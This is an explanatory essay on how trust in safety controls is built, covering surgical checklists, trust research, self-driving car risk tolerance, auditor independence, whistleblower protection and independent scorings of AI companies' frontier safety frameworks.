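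In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when teams introduced a safety checklist. Ontario later pushed all its hospitals to adopt one, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. A 2014 study of 101 of these hospitals found that the death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be chance. The two results are not fully comparable, because Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Still, a regulator who saw only the reported use of the checklist would have expected a much larger effect.

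The best argument for a legal duty to keep records is that it makes failures visible afterwards. Haddon-Cave could show what had gone wrong with the Nimrod partly because the aircraft's safety case listed hazards that nobody had dealt with. Prosecutors could charge Cruise because the law required a crash report and Cruise had filed a false one. By contrast, the patients who sued over TruDi had much less evidence.

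Both arguments hold, because records cannot save the first victim but may save later ones if somebody competent reads them in time. An authority that only checks whether each document exists will encourage companies to produce documents. It could instead ask the lift company for the maximum failure rate that Article 9 required it to set before sale, and for the actual rate in hotels since then. If the company had allowed one miss in 10,000 and its lifts were missing one in 2,000, the authority would have grounds to act before anyone died.

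## What makes users, regulators and staff trust these controls

Hotel guests can't read the safety file of the lift they use, and most patients never see the test results of the software that monitors them. They rely on the manufacturer, the hospital or an inspector. Their trust doesn't make the system safer, and it protects them only if it matches how safe the system is.

### Trust and trustworthiness

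*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *Trustworthiness* is whether the other party deserves that trust. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Tesla drivers who looked away for ten seconds trusted Autopilot too much. A nurse who ignores a good sepsis alarm because the last one was useless trusts it too little, and her patient may die. A company can increase trust by buying advertising, but this makes excessive trust worse.

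According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the task. Benevolence is wanting to do the other person good for reasons besides profit, and integrity is keeping to principles that the other person accepts. A driverless car can have only ability. A passenger who wonders about benevolence or integrity is asking whether the company would take the cars off the road if they became dangerous, and whether it would tell anyone.

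A system's ability also varies from task to task. A chatbot that names the right illness from a doctor's written summary may fail when given a patient's own description, so a user who trusts it equally with both could trust it too much with the patient's description.

People can also cooperate without trust if someone will punish a betrayal. Much of a regulator's work depends on this. An inspector who can demand a car's logs doesn't have to believe the company's account of a crash. The model is limited here because it is a theory of how one person comes to trust another at work, and millions of users may judge a company differently.

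### Trust after a failure

People tend to forgive a failure of competence more readily than a failure of honesty. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) draws on earlier research to explain why. People treat one success as good evidence of skill but one mistake as only weak evidence of incompetence, because anyone can perform badly occasionally. They treat one deception as strong evidence of dishonesty, because they assume that only a dishonest person would deceive them. A later honest act does little to change that judgement, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them.

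A few good rides are a poor way to judge whether a car is safe. A car that crashed once in every thousand rides would still complete ten in a row without a crash 99 times in 100, and a passenger who has had ten good rides may feel quite sure that the car is safe.

Kim and colleagues tested what an accused person should say. They showed 200 students a video of a job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter had heard that the applicant once understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others that she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

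The apology generally restored more trust than the denial when the accusation was ignorance, and less when it was deceit. This pattern appeared in three of the five measures: how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. Neither answer brought trust back to the level that students in a pilot study had felt before they heard the accusation.

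In a second experiment, with 444 students, an official ruling then showed whether she was guilty. The pattern held for four of the five measures, and students generally trusted her less if the ruling contradicted her answer. But an applicant who had falsely denied a deliberate offence did almost as well on most measures as one who had confessed. The researchers call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more.

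*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found in two laboratory studies that silence is also a poor response to accusations of either incompetence or dishonesty, because the accused neither disputes their guilt nor promises to do better. Cruise's failure was at first one of competence, because its software misjudged where an injured woman was. The company turned it into a question of honesty by leaving out that the car had dragged her.

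The students in these experiments judged an actress they had never met, over a tax return that could not hurt anyone. A regulator deals with the same company for years and can obtain its files, and a false statement to a regulator can be a crime. A company would therefore be unwise to act on the result about false denials, but the result gives regulators a good reason to check denials.

### How much safer than people

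Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people about the traffic risks they would accept. Some respondents rated risks from self-driving cars and others rated the same risks from human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate both equally. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

By Waymo's own figures, human drivers have five to six times as many injury crashes as its cars. That puts Waymo past the lower of these thresholds for injuries, but nobody can yet say whether it has passed it for deaths. Even so, in an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, only 13 per cent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one, and about six in ten said they would be afraid to.

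People have been cautious about medical AI too. In a Pew survey from December 2022, 60 per cent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI. Yet by January 2026 more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. The survey is old and the two figures cover different populations, but they suggest that people may use a system long before they say they trust it.

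In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that demanding near-perfect machines itself kills people. He describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came faster than the staff could answer, and videos of stranded cars spread online. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights without a crash. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, and few of those deaths make the national news.

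The example slightly favours Waymo, since a stranded car can block an ambulance, but there is evidence for the general argument. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled what would happen if the United States allowed self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives under most assumptions, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

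Slotkin blames the public's high standard on nearly every driver's belief that they are above average. But many of them are right, because a few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each over some period and a tenth has 11. The average is two, so nine of the ten drivers are safer than average. A car 10 per cent safer than average would have 1.8 crashes. If all ten drivers switched to it, crashes would fall from 20 to 18. If only the nine careful ones switched, crashes would rise to about 27.

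So a careful driver has good reason to refuse a car that is only slightly better than average. The same driver has good reason to accept a car that matches Waymo's record, which would have about 0.4 crashes in this example and be safer than any of the ten. Delaying a car like that until it is perfect would lead to more deaths. But it still makes sense to wait for evidence, because without it nobody can tell the two cars apart. A bad early release can also slow adoption if it makes people stop trusting safer cars from other companies.

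### Evidence for each group

Different groups are in a position to check different things:

| Group | What they can check | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Injuries and near misses per mile or per use | Published incident data |
| Regulators | Logs, video and internal reports | Access for investigators, outside audit |
| Clinicians | False alarms and missed cases on their own wards | Local tests, with results sent to staff |
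| Insurers | Claims, and how the company manages hazards | Outside audit, disclosure as a condition of cover |
| Employees | What happened to colleagues who raised concerns | Protected reporting |

Few users will ever open a file of crash data, but they can trust the data if competent outsiders examine it, as researchers did with Waymo's, and if the company would be caught leaving something out. The data also has to include the number of miles or uses. ChatGPT's users have much less evidence, because OpenAI has published how far it reduced inadequate replies about suicide but not how common they were to begin with.

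Clinicians soon learn how often an alarm is false, because they respond to it. They are less likely to notice the cases it misses, since no alert prompts them to look. A hospital should therefore regularly send each ward a list of missed cases. This may lower the staff's trust in the alarm, which is the right result if they had been treating silence as a sign that a patient was safe.

### Who chooses the auditor

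Regulators seldom have enough staff to read everything a company produces, so they also depend on audits. Aviation has the most developed system. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers of aircraft software must document its whole development so that the authorities can trace and audit each step. The paper argues that this has helped innovation by clarifying who is liable for what.

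An audit is worth little if the auditor depends on the company it audits. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging a safety case, but auditors have the same incentive to please a company that chooses and pays them. A regulator could collect a fee from every AI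 provider and assign the auditors itself.

### What insurers can add

An insurer that misjudges a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to assess dangers carefully. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they meet the legal minimum. Good records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. That gives companies a reason to write hazards down, even when lawyers advise against it because plaintiffs might find the records.

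Kierans and colleagues also recall a 1932 US case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, a company that ignores NIST's voluntary framework might be liable even if its competitors ignore it too.

Insurers have no financial reason to worry about losses above a policy's limit. US law caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident, and the damage could far exceed the cap.

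### Staff who report hazards

Employees often notice a hazard before anyone outside does, as OpenAI's testers did when an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off. Whether they report it depends on what they expect to happen if they do. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the person who brings bad news. Employees keep bad news from such a boss because they can predict how he will react.

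Changing a procedure may do more to win employees' trust than telling them that management values openness. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed employees for 14 months and found that their trust in top management rose after their employer introduced an appraisal system they considered more acceptable. The new system raised trust by improving employees' view of management's ability, benevolence and integrity. The study was not a fully randomised experiment and did not concern safety, but appraisals do affect whether an engineer can delay a release without harming their career.

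Aviation has a good procedure for near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report them to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The procedure works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone. It doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so it could not have replaced a truthful crash report from Cruise.

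Employees need to be able to report a warning outside the company if the company ignores it. This requires legal protection against dismissal and a contract that doesn't forbid criticism. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. An employee worried about a chatbot's replies to one suicidal teenager would probably have to rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for people who report suspected violations of the law.

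### Scoring the AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are a good test of how much outsiders can see of safety controls. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published *safety frameworks*, documents that set out how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria, which were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted areas. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

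The median score was 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks them. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A company that copied the best provision from each of its competitors would score 75 per cent for risk governance. A lack of known methods therefore can't explain the low median score, although the benchmark is deliberately demanding for such a young industry.

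These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a short document. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although it had committed in its framework to share them. They also scored whether a process existed, not how good it was. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came second for risk governance. They disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

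The frameworks also change. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 the company replaced the version that the researchers had scored. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the company's main reason: catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders now have less reason to rely on the company's next promise, even though revising a promise openly is more honest than breaking it quietly.

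A later scoring looked at more than the documents. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Five companies appear in both scorings:

| Company | Risk governance in the framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance and accountability (Future of Life Institute) |
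|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |

The two agree only about the top of the table. The institute's experts also considered each company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and how it had treated people who spoke up. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The experts found that several companies' conduct did not match their policies, most clearly at Meta, which had enforced an agreement that barred criticism of the company. They also recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the company's safety advisory group.

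Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the grades rest largely on public documents, news reports and what companies chose to disclose. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire. The institute is also not neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told the press that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The outside experts set the grades, but the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

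Better access would help more than better scoring. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, much as the factories in Gujarat paid their auditors. Paying testers is normal, but the money should not come from the company they are testing.

### Harm to a single user

Parents of a teenager who uses ChatGPT would learn very little from even a perfect score. Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, typically cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the AI itself. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage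 from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. If a chatbot contributed to 50 suicides a year, the deaths would take decades to reach OpenAI's threshold and would not count toward xAI's.

NVIDIA and Cohere are partial exceptions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that they put more emphasis on the risks of particular uses. Companies can also fairly reply that they wrote these frameworks for catastrophes and handle other dangers elsewhere, as OpenAI does with its work on mental health. But the risk officers, advisory groups and board committees that earn points in the scoring are there for catastrophes. The frameworks don't show that the same people could stop a release because it might endanger users one at a time.

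The Future of Life Institute covers this somewhat better. It has added an indicator for major incidents and how companies respond to them, though this is only one of 37 indicators. Its experts also considered the Raine family's lawsuit when they graded OpenAI. The institute acknowledges that it probably understates harms such as self-harm and wrongful death because it relies on standard tests and documented incidents. One of its experts called the companies' own risk assessments "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

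To score a company on how it deals with harm to individual users, evaluators would ask how many deaths and serious injuries it has learned of, how long it took to act on each, who can withdraw a model that endangers a few people, and whether outside testers may publish their findings. An auditor the company did not choose could then check the answers against the company's logs.
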